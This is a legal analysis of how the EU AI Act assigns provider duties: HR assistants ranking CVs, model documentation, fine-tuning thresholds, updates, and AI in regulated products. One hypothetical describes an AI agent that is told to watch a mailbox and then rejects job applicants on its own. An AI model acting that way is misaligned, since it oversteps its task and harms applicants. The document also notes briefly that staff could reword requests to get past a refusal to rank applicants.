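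| An agent screens applicants unasked | Unsettled, but probably not | Probably software company | Article 3(12), for want of a better rule |

In one of Schnurr's examples, a company licenses an assistant for all its employees. HR staff use it to summarise CVs and transcripts, but still screen and rank candidates by hand. Schnurr thinks it is unclear whether this use is close enough to a high-risk purpose to trigger Article 25(1)(c).

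Whether the assistant is high-risk seems to depend on the kind of summary it writes. The European Commission accepts that software which only displays an applicant's unaltered employment history may fall outside the hiring entry, and that describing applications without giving weight to anything may be a preparatory task. It treats "competence profiles" that affect who reaches the shortlist as high-risk. So a list of each applicant's jobs, dates and qualifications is probably not high-risk, but a paragraph on how well each applicant would suit the shop probably is. If the exemption applies, the assistant does not become high-risk and the retailer does not become a provider.

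Plain summaries only narrowly qualify as a preparatory task, though. The language model selects what to leave out, and if it drops a voluntary job but keeps a gap in employment, it has affected the applicant's chances without expressing any opinion. The Commission's main example of a preparatory task is a system that gives an official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidance without analysing the case itself, whereas a CV summary is about the case itself. Summaries are also likely to carry more weight with an officer who reads them instead of ninety CVs than with one who reads the CVs and uses the summaries as reminders. None of the Commission's hiring examples is a plain CV summary, although this must be one of the first things an HR department would try.

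**Comparisons.** HR staff in the same example also ask the assistant to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. A table of each candidate's years of experience and degrees might still count as a neutral arrangement of facts. If the assistant also indicates which candidate looks stronger, it is evaluating people, and the profiling rule excludes any exemption. The retailer's HR officer goes further than the staff in Schnurr's example by asking for the ten best candidates.

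That settles what kind of activity this is, but not whether the assistant has become a high-risk system. The software company never intended the assistant for hiring, so its classification can change only if the retailer has modified its purpose. Whether typing a request does that is the most disputed point in the case. If it does, the retailer is the provider of a high-risk system. Otherwise, the high-risk rules do not apply to the assistant, even though it has ranked ninety people.

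Schnurr finds the same uncertainty at a university, where teaching staff use an assistant to draft exam exercises and sample solutions, then grade the students' answers by hand. Annex III covers systems for evaluating learning outcomes. Drafting a sample solution seems closer to evaluation than drafting an exercise, because the teacher measures every student's answer against the solution. A mistake in it could lower the whole class's marks.

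**A ranking tool.** Suppose the retailer builds a program that connects to the assistant. The program takes a job description and a batch of CVs, inserts them into a carefully written prompt and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. This is the clearest of Schnurr's examples. The company that builds the tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given a general-purpose system a listed purpose. The European Commission likewise treats a tool that names the "top 5 candidates" as high-risk, even though recruiters can override it. Even without Article 25(1)(c), the retailer would arguably be a provider, because it has developed a system and put it into service for its own use.

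Because the trigger is the new purpose and not the programming, a saved prompt might have the same effect. An HR officer could save the prompt that produced the ten best CVs and share it with colleagues under the name "Shortlist". The department would then have something that works like a ranking tool and has no other purpose, even though no one had written any code.

The retailer may have difficulty getting the necessary documents even if the software company is willing to help. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that the company behind an assistant may not have full information about the model inside it, as when Microsoft offers Copilot using OpenAI's GPT model. The retailer would then be asking the software company for answers that only the model's developer has.

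A shop manager going on holiday tells an AI agent to look after the shared mailbox, which contains job applications. The agent reads them, decides that some are weak and sends those applicants rejections. Nobody set the agent up for recruitment, and the manager may not have known that the applications were there.

Schnurr considers Article 25(1)(c) ill-suited to such a case, because the purpose emerges from the system's own behaviour and nobody has chosen it. The draft is of limited help, because the European Commission would assess an agent's linked actions as a whole only if together they serve "an intended high-risk purpose", which leaves open who intended it. However, under the draft, a component that does only a narrow task generally cannot use the exemption if it is part of an interconnected, agentic system with a high-risk purpose.

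Under the present text, the retailer has probably not modified the agent's purpose, at least until it finds out what the agent is doing and lets it continue. The software company is more likely to be responsible under the high-risk rules, if anyone is. It markets the agent broadly, as able to "run your office", so paragraph 12 would apply unless the company has consistently excluded hiring. If it has, the rejected applicants have no provider of a high-risk system to hold responsible.

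### Who decides what the assistant is for

Comparing candidates is a difficult case because two provisions of the EU AI Act don't match. Article 3(12) defines a system's purpose by the provider's documents. Article 25(1)(c) is written as if a customer can modify that purpose, but an HR officer who types a request doesn't change those documents.

On a strict reading, the request does not change the assistant's intended purpose. The European Commission equates intended use with the purpose "as defined by the provider" and concludes in paragraph 77 that a system without a listed purpose cannot be high-risk under Annex III. The concept of foreseeable misuse also supports this reading, because hardly any misuse would remain if every use outside the intended purpose modified that purpose. Under this reading, only someone who gives the assistant a new description could become its provider, as the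 retailer does when it builds a ranking tool and explains to staff what the tool is for.

The rival reading makes the user's conduct decisive. Schnurr's paper on information sharing adopts this reading, arguing that deploying a general-purpose system in a high-risk field "would likely" modify its purpose and make the deployer the provider. The wording of Article 25(1)(c) supports it by expressly naming deployers and general-purpose systems. Deployers seldom write sales material or technical documentation, so a test based on such documents alone would rarely cover them. The Commission included hiring in the list because recruitment controls entry to the labour market and employers hold most of the power in it. This reading fits that reason, since losing an interview harms an applicant equally whether or not the software's manual mentions recruitment.

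Schnurr applies the broader reading with hesitation. The companion paper on evolving AI systems, published the same month, calls the position of HR staff who summarise and compare CVs "less clear".

A position between the two seems the most defensible. The retailer modifies the assistant's purpose when it decides, as an organisation, to use it to choose applicants. A written policy, a training session or the shared "Shortlist" prompt would be good evidence of such a decision, but one officer's experiment on one afternoon would not. On this reading, Article 25(1)(c) can apply to some deployers, while other uses can still count as misuse. This also fits Schnurr's distinction between deliberately choosing to deploy a system in a high-risk area and slowly drifting into it through the everyday actions of staff.

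However, it has an unpleasant side effect. A retailer that writes careful rules on how HR may use the assistant creates evidence that it has changed the assistant's purpose, while one that overlooks the use and sets no rules avoids creating that evidence. Banning the use altogether would be safe, but HR staff may ignore the ban. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which will need to address this kind of drift for employers to know their legal position.

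### Employers as accidental providers

Schnurr mainly objects that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers of high-risk systems. General-purpose assistants are designed and used for all kinds of work, so a rule triggered by each use would no longer match the burden to the risk. The CERRE series in which both papers appeared received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and Microsoft sells this kind of assistant. That is a reason to read the papers with some care, but the objection is serious.

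The European Commission's draft makes the problem more serious. It exempts a system that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications supplied by a recruiter, but classes as high-risk a system that works out the necessary qualifications from a general description of the job. An HR officer who types "write an advert for a store manager" is asking the assistant to work out the qualifications. If such a request were enough to change the assistant's purpose, a large share of employers with an office subscription would become providers, and very few of them could carry out a conformity assessment.

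One reply is that the employer can keep the assistant out of recruitment or buy a program made for hiring, whose seller will be the provider. The listed uses are limited in number, and choosing among ninety applicants affects people's livelihoods whether or not the software is specialised. Exempting employers because they used a general tool would also reward them for using software that nobody had tested for hiring.

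Another reply is that Article 6(3) exempts the harmless cases. This reply is weaker because the Commission reads the exemptions narrowly, although the Act lets it add new ones by secondary legislation. A new exemption for drafting job advertisements, for example, would cover the store manager example without exempting the ranking of applicants.

Neither reply solves the underlying problem. It would be reasonable to expect the retailer to have a competent person check the assistant's choices, but the Act places duties of this kind only on deployers of high-risk systems. If the software company has excluded hiring, the assistant becomes high-risk only if the retailer is treated as its provider. The retailer therefore has either a developer's duties or none of the high-risk duties. A high threshold for what counts as changing the assistant's purpose spares more employers a developer's duties,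 but it leaves the casual ranking of applicants to data protection and discrimination law.

### Disclaimers that empty the rule

The opposite objection is that software companies can easily avoid the high-risk rules by adding a sentence that excludes recruitment. That sentence keeps hiring out of the assistant's intended purpose under Article 3(12) and releases the company from having to help a customer under Article 25(2). The company can keep selling the assistant to firms with HR departments, while any responsibility for ranking applicants falls on the customer or on nobody.

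In paragraph 12 of the draft, the Commission deals well with the crudest version of the trick. The software company cannot forbid recruitment in its terms while advertising it on its website. Nor can it stay silent about recruitment and sell the assistant as suitable for everything. It has to stop promoting the assistant for hiring anywhere, which has a real commercial cost. A company that wants the HR market would have to offer a separate product and accept a provider's duties for it. Employers could then at least buy a properly assessed tool.

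The answer is less convincing for a company that consistently excludes hiring from the permitted uses of its assistant but knows that customers use it for hiring anyway. In paragraph 12, the European Commission takes feasible and foreseeable uses into account where a provider has failed to limit its system. It does not explain whether a consistent limit still counts once the provider has good evidence that customers ignore it, although under the draft's wording it probably does.

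The same sentence in the terms of service might release the company from cooperating even if contradictory advertising means that the assistant was high-risk all along, because Article 25(2) requires only that the company has "clearly specified" its restriction. Article 25(1)(c) applies to a system that "has not been classified as high-risk". If this refers to the company's own decision, and the company wrongly classified its assistant as not high-risk, the retailer could take over duties that should have been the company's. It makes more sense to ask how the company should have classified the assistant, so that the retailer takes over only if the original classification was right. An authority can challenge a wrong classification, but the retailer would have to wait for it to do so.

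A software company could partly enforce its exclusion by making the assistant decline to rank job applicants. HR staff might get round this by rewording the request, and the assistant might refuse some innocent requests, such as one to compare the people who wrote three reports. But the HR officer would learn of the restriction from the refusal, at the moment it mattered. Neither Article 25(2) nor the draft clearly requires such a measure, so the company can rely on a sentence in documents that the officer has probably never read.

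## Bought-in models, components and constant updates

The software company behind the retailer's assistant may rent its model from a developer, license a document reader from another firm, and receive new versions of both whenever their makers release them.

The EU AI Act requires suppliers to pass information to the companies that build on their work. It also places a provider's duties on anyone who changes a model or a high-risk system so much that the law treats the result as new.

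### What model companies owe their customers

The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out four main duties for the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The provider must keep technical documentation ready for the authorities, supply documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their AI systems, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

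The documentation for other companies matters most to the software company. It must enable those companies to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act. The model company must also keep it up to date. But Article 53 also protects trade secrets, and it doesn't cover the case where the software company cannot comply without learning one. The retailer, as a deployer, has no right to the documentation under Article 53.

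Article 53's information duties do not cover every bought-in model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify, even if its training took ten times that amount. So if a company builds interview software on a transcription model that transcribes some accents poorly, Article 53 gives the company no right to be told about the problem.

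Providers of open-source models do not have to supply the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. Under the European Commission's strict reading, a model does not qualify for this exemption if its licence forbids commercial use or requires a separate licence above a certain number of users. The exemption exists because a model is considered transparent enough if its parameters, its architecture and information on its use are public. That helps a company with the skill to test the model, but the parameters don't show what the developer trained it on. The Commission accepts this, which is why open-source developers must still publish the training summary.

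A foreign model company can also avoid the duties by clearly excluding the EU market in its terms. If a software company builds the model into a product anyway and sells it in the EU, the guidelines treat the software company as the model's provider, so it has to document a model it did not train.

Companies whose models were already on the market when Article 53 took effect in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

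### Written agreements for high-risk systems

Article 25(4) also requires a written agreement, but only if the finished system is high-risk. The system's provider and each third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it must specify what information, technical access and other help the provider will get. The agreement must enable the provider to "fully comply" with the Act. The Digital Omnibus added AI models to the list of supplies by name, according to the AI Act Service Desk's text.

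Article 25(4) has its own open-source exception, which does not match the one in Article 53. Suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence need no written agreement, but the exception does not cover general-purpose AI models. Suppose a recruitment start-up downloads a free and open-source general-purpose model that poses no systemic risk and builds a CV-ranking program on it. Article 53 does not entitle the start-up to any documentation, yet Article 25(4) requires it to have a written agreement with the developer about documentation. The developer may never have heard of the start-up and has little reason to negotiate with everyone who downloads the model. The only practical way to comply would probably be for the developer to publish standard terms of assistance alongside the model.

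Article 25(4) does not apply to the retailer's office assistant as long as the assistant is not high-risk, so the software company has to rely on Article 53 and whatever its commercial contract with the model company provides.

### When fine-tuning creates a new model provider

A software company can also fine-tune a bought-in model, which means training it further on the company's own data. The Act doesn't specify how much fine-tuning makes the company the provider of a new model. The European Commission says the fine-tuning must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

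| What the modifier knows about the original model | Threshold for the modification |
|---|---|
| Training took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP (an invented figure) | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Training compute unknown, model poses systemic risk | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Training compute unknown, no systemic risk | About 3.3 × 10²² FLOP |

The last two rows apply only if the modifier cannot estimate the original figure. Their values are a third of 10²⁵, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, and a third of 10²³, the level the guidelines use for a general-purpose model.

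An example shows how far away the threshold is. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the number of parameters as it was, so the comparison comes down to the amount of data. Suppose the model company trained its model on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A software company then fine-tunes it on 100,000 CVs of 1,000 tokens each and runs through them three times:

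100,000 × 1,000 × 3 = 300 million tokens

300 million / 15 trillion = 0.00002, or 0.002%

0.00002 × 3 × 10²⁵ = 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP

To reach a third, the software company would need 5 trillion tokens, which at three passes means about 1.7 billion CVs.

Most companies that put AI into a product call somebody else's model and do no training, so their share of the training compute is zero. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, uses a customer-facing chatbot as its example of integrating a model without material modification. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the test at present and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

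Under the fallback figures, a model company's secrecy about training compute counts against its customers. If the original model is above the guidelines' own levels, a modifier that doesn't know the model's training compute always faces a threshold at least as strict as the true one. For instance, if training took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third is 3 × 10²⁴, but a customer that cannot find this out has to use a figure 90 times lower. The CV example would remain far below either figure.

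A company that does cross the threshold has to document only its modification and the data it added. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modified model counts as posing it too, and the company must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk.

The test is easy to apply, but it measures how much training a company did rather than what the training changed. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy. Fine-tuning on one employer's past hires could alter which applicants a model ranks highest while leaving its general abilities largely unchanged. The result would not count as a new model under the rules for models, so any control has to come from the rules for the high-risk system that uses it.

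It may also be unclear who modified a model, for example when a customer fine-tunes it on the model company's servers. The guidelines suggest that control of the parameters may be an important factor in such cases. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, advises model companies and their licensees to address the division of responsibility in their contracts.

### When an update creates a new system

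Under Article 25(1)(b) of the Act, a customer that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change, made after the system has gone on the market or into service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose for which the system was assessed.

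The system then needs a new conformity assessment, but Schnurr points out that the Commission's handbook on EU product rules does not require companies to repeat tests on anything the change did not affect.

An ordinary office assistant has never had a conformity assessment, so there is nothing to compare a change with. The concept of substantial modification is easier to apply to a program sold for ranking job applicants. In Schnurr's main example, a retailer buys such a program, which the vendor has had assessed for entry-level shop jobs. HR staff later use it to choose existing employees for promotion, feed it performance reviews and attendance records, and add a feature that analyses video recordings. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification because the purpose, data and functions have all changed.

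Smaller changes are harder to classify. If the retailer extends the program to all its vacancies, it is still using it for recruitment, the same listed use, and Schnurr finds this case ambiguous. But Article 3(23) refers to the purpose that the provider assessed. If the assessment covered only entry-level jobs, ranking candidates for finance director looks like a different purpose.

Suppose the HR department regularly retrains the program on the last twelve months of applications. The purpose and type of data stay the same, but the program may become less accurate for some groups of applicants. Whether this is a substantial modification depends largely on the vendor's first assessment. If the vendor planned for retraining, set limits on how much performance could change and described tests to check it, a change within those limits is not a substantial modification. Article 43(4) applies this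 principle to systems that keep learning after sale. Without such a plan, a large enough change could make the retailer the provider, because the retailer did the retraining.

The vendor may also let customers set the weight of each factor in an applicant's score. For example, one applicant might score 9 for experience and 4 for weekend availability, while another scores 5 and 9. With weights of 70% for experience and 30% for availability, the first applicant wins by 7.5 to 6.2. If HR changes the weights to 40% and 60%, the second wins by 7.4 to 6.0. Applicants who care for children at weekends may now do worse as a group, although nobody has changed the code or the training data.

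It would be strange to make the retailer a provider for using a control that came with the product. The better view is that a vendor which supplies such a control has foreseen its use and should have assessed the whole range of settings it allows. A vendor that tested only the default setting has foreseen that customers will move the weights, but hasn't checked the effects. Article 3(23) doesn't settle whether foreseeing the change without testing it is enough.

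The vendor may replace the general-purpose model inside the program with a newer one, which can change the rankings much more than a new set of weights would. It should not be enough for the assessment to reserve the right to change models, because that doesn't address how a change would affect the rankings. A set of tests that any replacement must pass would be much better evidence of planning.

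A vendor that rents its model might not choose when this happens. The European Commission's guidelines treat everything a model company does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. An update could therefore make the hiring program legally new even though the model legally stays the same. Read literally, Article 25(1)(b) could make the model company the provider of the hiring program, since it covers any "other third-party" that makes a substantial modification. That is unlikely to be the intention, since the model company may not know the program exists. Vendors can reduce the problem by paying for access to a fixed version of the model, if the model company offers one, and testing the next version before switching to it.

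### Guidance still to come

*Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists the Commission's promised guidelines on Article 25 among its planned documents, along with a separate set on substantial modification. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* reported that the AI Office would work on several sets of guidelines this year, but neither the Article 25 guidelines nor those on substantial modification seem to have appeared by early December 2026, even as drafts.

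Schnurr suggests that the guidelines should list examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, defines that term very similarly. Under the Commission's draft guidance on that law, the test is whether a software update creates or increases a risk that the original risk assessment did not anticipate. This test would in principle work well for hiring software too, but a new security hole is usually easier to recognise than a gradual change in who gets interviews.

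Any test that looks at one update at a time can miss gradual change. If each monthly retraining cut one group's chance of an interview by 1%, no single update would look important, but after two years the group's chance would be about 21% lower. Schnurr therefore raises the possibility of a periodic check on whether many small updates have together become a substantial modification. Schnurr acknowledges that this would add work for vendors, but the check seems necessary for products that change every week.

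### An update that breaks another system

A change to one product can also damage another that nobody has touched. Schnurr describes a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors, each of which works acceptably on its own:

- System A estimates before an operation how likely a patient is to die or suffer major complications.
- System B suggests doses of anaesthetic and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
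- System C watches patients on the ward and raises an alarm sooner for those whom A rates as high-risk.
- System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly on the basis of C's estimates.

The vendor of A recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the vendors of B and C validated their systems with A's old scores, and the new scores may fall outside the range they tested.

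Here is an invented example of how this could harm a patient. Suppose C treats patients with a score of 10% or more as high-risk and sounds the alarm when their heart rate reaches 110. For everyone else, the alarm sounds at 130. The old version of A gave an 82-year-old patient a score of 12%. The new version gives 8%, which is more accurate, but C's alarm now won't sound until the patient's heart rate reaches 130. C's vendor chose that limit for patients whom the old version rated as low-risk, who were mostly younger and fitter. D may then free the patient's intensive-care bed too early because C has not reported a problem.

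It is hard to identify anyone who has broken a rule. The vendor of A improved its product and kept to its plan. The vendors of B, C and D changed nothing, and the hospital only connected products that had each passed an assessment. Article 3(23) applies only if an AI system has changed, and C's code and settings are the same as before. An authority could treat the four products as one system, which would make the update to A a change to the whole. That system would then need a provider, and the obvious candidate is the hospital, which cannot inspect the inner workings of any of the four products.

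Article 25(4) might help if A counts as a system "used" in C. The vendor of C would then need a written agreement with the vendor of A, and the agreement could require notice of every recalibration. But the hospital picked the products, and their vendors may have no dealings with each other. Providers must also monitor their systems after sale, so the vendor of C should eventually notice the missed alarms, though perhaps only after patients are harmed. The most reliable safeguard is probably for the hospital to test the systems together before it accepts an update, because only the hospital knows how it has connected them.

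The same thing can happen in recruitment with less visible results. If one program extracts each applicant's years of experience from a CV and another uses that figure to rank them, an update to the first program can reorder the shortlist.

### Systems already on the market

Many systems will be on sale before the high-risk duties begin. Under the amended Article 111(2), as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, the Act applies to the operators of these systems only if the design changes significantly after the duties start. They start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, a date that Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also gives, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The exemption does not cover the Act's bans.

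The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers as well as providers, so an employer that uses an exempt CV-ranking program has none of the high-risk duties either. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they have changed, but private employers have no such deadline.

This kind of exemption suits a machine that doesn't change after it leaves the factory. A cloud program that its vendor updates every week will have gone through 52 versions by December 2028, and each update could count as a significant change in design. Recital 177 of the Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. This helps only partly, because the definition of substantial modification depends on what the provider foresaw in its first conformity assessment, and an exempt system may never have had one.

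On a strict reading, no updates were foreseen, so the first one that affects accuracy or human oversight ends the exemption. Every employer using the program would take on a deployer's duties that day because of an update it did not choose. On a lenient reading, routine updates never amount to a change of design, however many there are, and the exemption could last as long as the product. The strict reading fits the purpose of the Act better, but vendors have an obvious interest in the lenient one.

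The exemption also gives vendors a reason to leave faults unfixed. A vendor that finds its program unfair to older applicants might need to redesign the ranking, which could bring the whole system under the Act. It could instead leave the ranking unchanged and keep updating the screens, calendar and security. The Act doesn't make clear whether the "system" is the ranking feature or the whole program, and that partly determines whether this approach would work. However, the vendor's customers could still face discrimination claims, and a program that never improves becomes harder to sell.

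### Contracts and bargaining power

No company in the supply chain has everything that compliance requires. The model company decides when to change the model, the company that builds the product can test the result, and only the employer sees whom the program rejects. Schnurr notes that even a supplier with few customers may know little about how they use a general-purpose system. An original provider that checks the EU database might learn that a customer has registered a high-risk system built on its product.

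Schnurr's evidence consists of constructed cases, which CERRE discussed with companies, regulators and civil society groups. The cases show where information can get lost but not how often that happens.

CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) proposes to build on companies' existing contracts. Each company would get information from its direct supplier and pass on what its own customers need. Some of this information would be public, some would be confidential between the parties, and the most sensitive would go only to regulators. Contracts can be far more detailed than a law could be, because the parties know their own product. For example, a hiring vendor and a model company can agree on thirty days' notice of a new version, or on access for testing.

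Contracts can sometimes also decide who bears the duties. Under Article 25(1)(a), a company that puts its own name on somebody else's high-risk system becomes the provider, but a contract can allocate the duties differently. The rules on substantial modification and changed purpose include no such provision for contracts. A customer that modifies a system might therefore get its supplier to promise help or compensation, but an authority would still treat the customer as the provider.

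The main objection is that many of these contracts are not really negotiated. A hiring start-up with ten employees normally has to accept a large model company's standard terms or go without the model. Article 25(4) helps the start-up a little, because the supplier also has a legal duty to agree on the necessary help. But it sets no deadline and doesn't specify what the start-up should do if the supplier offers too little. The start-up could run out of money before an authority resolves its complaint, and it might soon need the same supplier again.

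Longer supply chains make this worse. CERRE accepts that the provider of a high-risk system may be unable to identify every supplier above it, let alone contract with each. If companies share information only with their direct partners, the start-up depends on what its supplier managed to get from its own supplier.

Contracts therefore seem to work well for arranging details between companies of similar strength, but poorly for securing the minimum that a small company needs. Article 53 comes closer to guaranteeing a minimum, since a model company owes the documentation to every company that builds on its model, however small. A similar duty to notify all customers before changing a model would help the start-up more than a right to negotiate. Article 25(4) lets the AI Office write template contract terms, but these would be voluntary, so a large supplier could still refuse a small customer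 who proposed them.

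## AI inside medical devices, machinery and other regulated products

Boilers, lifts and heart monitors had to meet safety rules long before they contained any AI. Manufacturers sell each one for a stated use. For the more dangerous kinds, an independent testing organisation (a "notified body" in EU law) normally has to examine the design or production before the first sale. When AI is built into such a product, the EU AI Act builds on these rules and doesn't need a list of uses like the one that covers hiring.

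### The two conditions in Article 6(1)

AI in a regulated product is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law must require a third-party conformity assessment for the product. The Annex I laws cover medical devices, toys, lifts, gas appliances, cars and aircraft, among others. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission says that a software update, an add-on or a remote service can meet the conditions just as AI inside the original product can.

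Under Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if it has a safety function, meaning that its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. It also qualifies if its failure or malfunction would endanger them. Only this definition applies, even where the law on lifts or machinery has its own definition of the term.

The Commission illustrates what counts as a safety component with two AI systems for household gas appliances. Both optimise energy use and could run in the same boiler. One adjusts combustion to save energy. Saving energy isn't a safety function, but the system is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or a fire. The other learns the household's habits and schedules the heating. It isn't a safety component, because a failure would only leave residents with a cold home or a higher bill.

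The failure route closes the loophole that let the office assistant's maker exclude hiring just by saying so in its documentation. If a fault in a boiler's combustion software could poison someone, the software is a safety component, even if the maker's brochures all describe it as an energy-saving feature. The relevant evidence is the product's design and the ways it can fail.

Some judgement is still needed, because the danger has to be more than theoretical. The Commission accepts, for instance, that a smart thermostat becomes a safety component if its failure could endanger health, not just cause discomfort. The same heating scheduler might therefore count as a safety component in sheltered housing but not in a student flat.

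Whether a product meets the condition about third-party assessment depends on how strictly the law treats that kind of product, whichever procedure the manufacturer picks. Some laws let a manufacturer check its own product if it follows official European standards, and the new toy regulation does this for certain toys. In the Commission's view, taking that option doesn't remove the AI from the high-risk category. The high-risk category also doesn't force the manufacturer to use a notified body where the product law offers a choice, according to a recital of the Digital Omnibus in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026).

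This makes the AI Act depend on other laws. If lawmakers dropped third-party assessment for some type of medical software, the AI in it would no longer be high-risk under Article 6(1), even though the AI Act itself had not changed.

### Who the provider is

Suppose the boiler maker buys its combustion software from a start-up. Article 25(3) makes the product manufacturer the provider of a high-risk AI safety component if the component goes on the market with the product under the manufacturer's name. The same applies if the component goes into service under that name after the boiler is sold, for example through an update. The rule covers products regulated by the laws listed in Section A of Annex I, including those on gas appliances, lifts and medical devices.

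The boiler maker therefore has to document the AI, manage its risks and get it through the conformity assessment, even if it has never trained a model. The start-up, as a supplier, must agree in writing with the boiler maker on the information and help it will provide. A household does not become a provider by adjusting the thermostat.

Article 25(3) gives the boiler maker a reason to ask early for the knowledge it needs, but doesn't supply that knowledge. The boiler maker chooses its components before the assessment and can reject software whose developer won't explain how it fails. The retailer was in a much worse position because it already had its AI assistant when an HR officer thought of using it on CVs.

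### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus as adopted, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), narrows the category of safety components. A new Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Article 6(1b) brings back any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. These changes should leave the combustion software in the high-risk category and the heating scheduler outside it.

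The new paragraphs leave it unclear whether an AI feature is high-risk if its failure would endanger only property. Article 3(14) still mentions danger to property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. For example, an AI feature might run a boiler's pump more efficiently, and its failure could flood a cellar without hurting anyone. Article 3(14) points towards high-risk status, but Article 6(1a) may exclude the feature if the flood doesn't count as a safety matter. The Commission wrote its draft guidelines before the Omnibus was final, so they don't resolve this.

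Under Article 6(1c), a product doesn't meet the condition in Article 6(1) if it needs third-party assessment only because it might interfere with radio signals in a way that doesn't affect health and safety. Almost anything with a wireless chip comes under radio law, so without this exception an appliance's AI could be classed as high-risk just because the appliance needs a radio-interference assessment.

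The Omnibus's biggest change was to move the Machinery Regulation from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly only to products under the laws in Section A. Very little of the Act applies directly to products under Section B, which already covered cars and aircraft. Lawmakers put AI requirements for those products into the product laws themselves.

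In return, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028, when the high-risk rules start for other regulated products. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

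The Commission has already missed its deadline for the high-risk guidelines. If it is also late with the rules that are to replace the AI Act's duties for machinery, neither set of duties will apply. The list of AI Act articles that the new rules are to reflect also omits Article 26, which contains the duties of deployers, so a factory that installs a robot would have to look to workplace safety law for its duties as a user.

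For products that stay in Section A, the Omnibus adds Article 2(13), which allows the Commission to limit particular AI Act duties where the product law already gives equal or better protection, provided the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission must specify the systems, duties and conditions by 2 August 2027. It must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how manufacturers can handle AI risks within their existing risk and quality management.

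### The dispute over double regulation

Medical devices were nearly moved to Section B, as machinery was. Medical Device Network reports that the European Parliament voted for the move by a large majority on 26 March 2026. The Council wanted to keep both sets of requirements, and its position prevailed in the final Omnibus.

Manufacturers had argued that the AI Act would make them prove the same things twice. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, by the industry's trade association MedTech Europe, gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. Under the Medical Devices Regulation, its maker must already show that the software works clinically, monitor it after sale and manage its safety throughout its life. The association argues that a separate procedure for the AI would repeat this work without adding any meaningful check for patients. It makes the same point about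 glucose monitors, where the risk from the AI is inseparable from the risk from the device.

BVMed's *AI Omnibus and MDR Revision* (2026), a position paper from German device makers, complained in March that national authorities, notified bodies authorised under the AI Act and the necessary standards were still missing. Adding a second set of requirements before anyone is ready to check them can delay a useful device without making it safer.

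Among opponents, Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned that AI devices would still be called "high-risk" but would have no meaningful high-risk obligations. It did not accept that copying AI Act requirements into device law would close the gap. The TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) called the plan a "sector exit" from the AI Act. The association represents German testing companies, which earn money from independent assessments. MedTech Europe's members also have a financial interest, since they would save money if there were fewer assessments.

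Much of the process overlaps, as the manufacturers say, but the content doesn't overlap completely. The Omnibus itself describes the AI Act as covering risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and weak resistance to attack. Suppose a cancer detector finds 96% of tumours in nine-tenths of patients and 80% in the remaining tenth. A clinical study that reports only the overall rate would show 94.4%, which looks good. A careful assessor under device law might ask for the breakdown, but the AI Act requires the provider to examine its data for bias whether or not the assessor asks.

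Which section a product falls under therefore matters less than whether its product law has to replace the AI Act's requirements. For machinery, the Omnibus sets a date for this and names the articles involved. The Commission's separate December 2025 proposal to revise medical device law offers less certainty. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, it would move devices to Section B, where the high-risk requirements would apply only if a later Commission act explicitly extended them to devices.

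That proposal is still pending. The Parliament's health committee voted on the device reform on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text, with some changes. On the day of the vote, the TÜV-Verband warned that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. The full Parliament aims to vote in early 2027, according to the Council of the EU.

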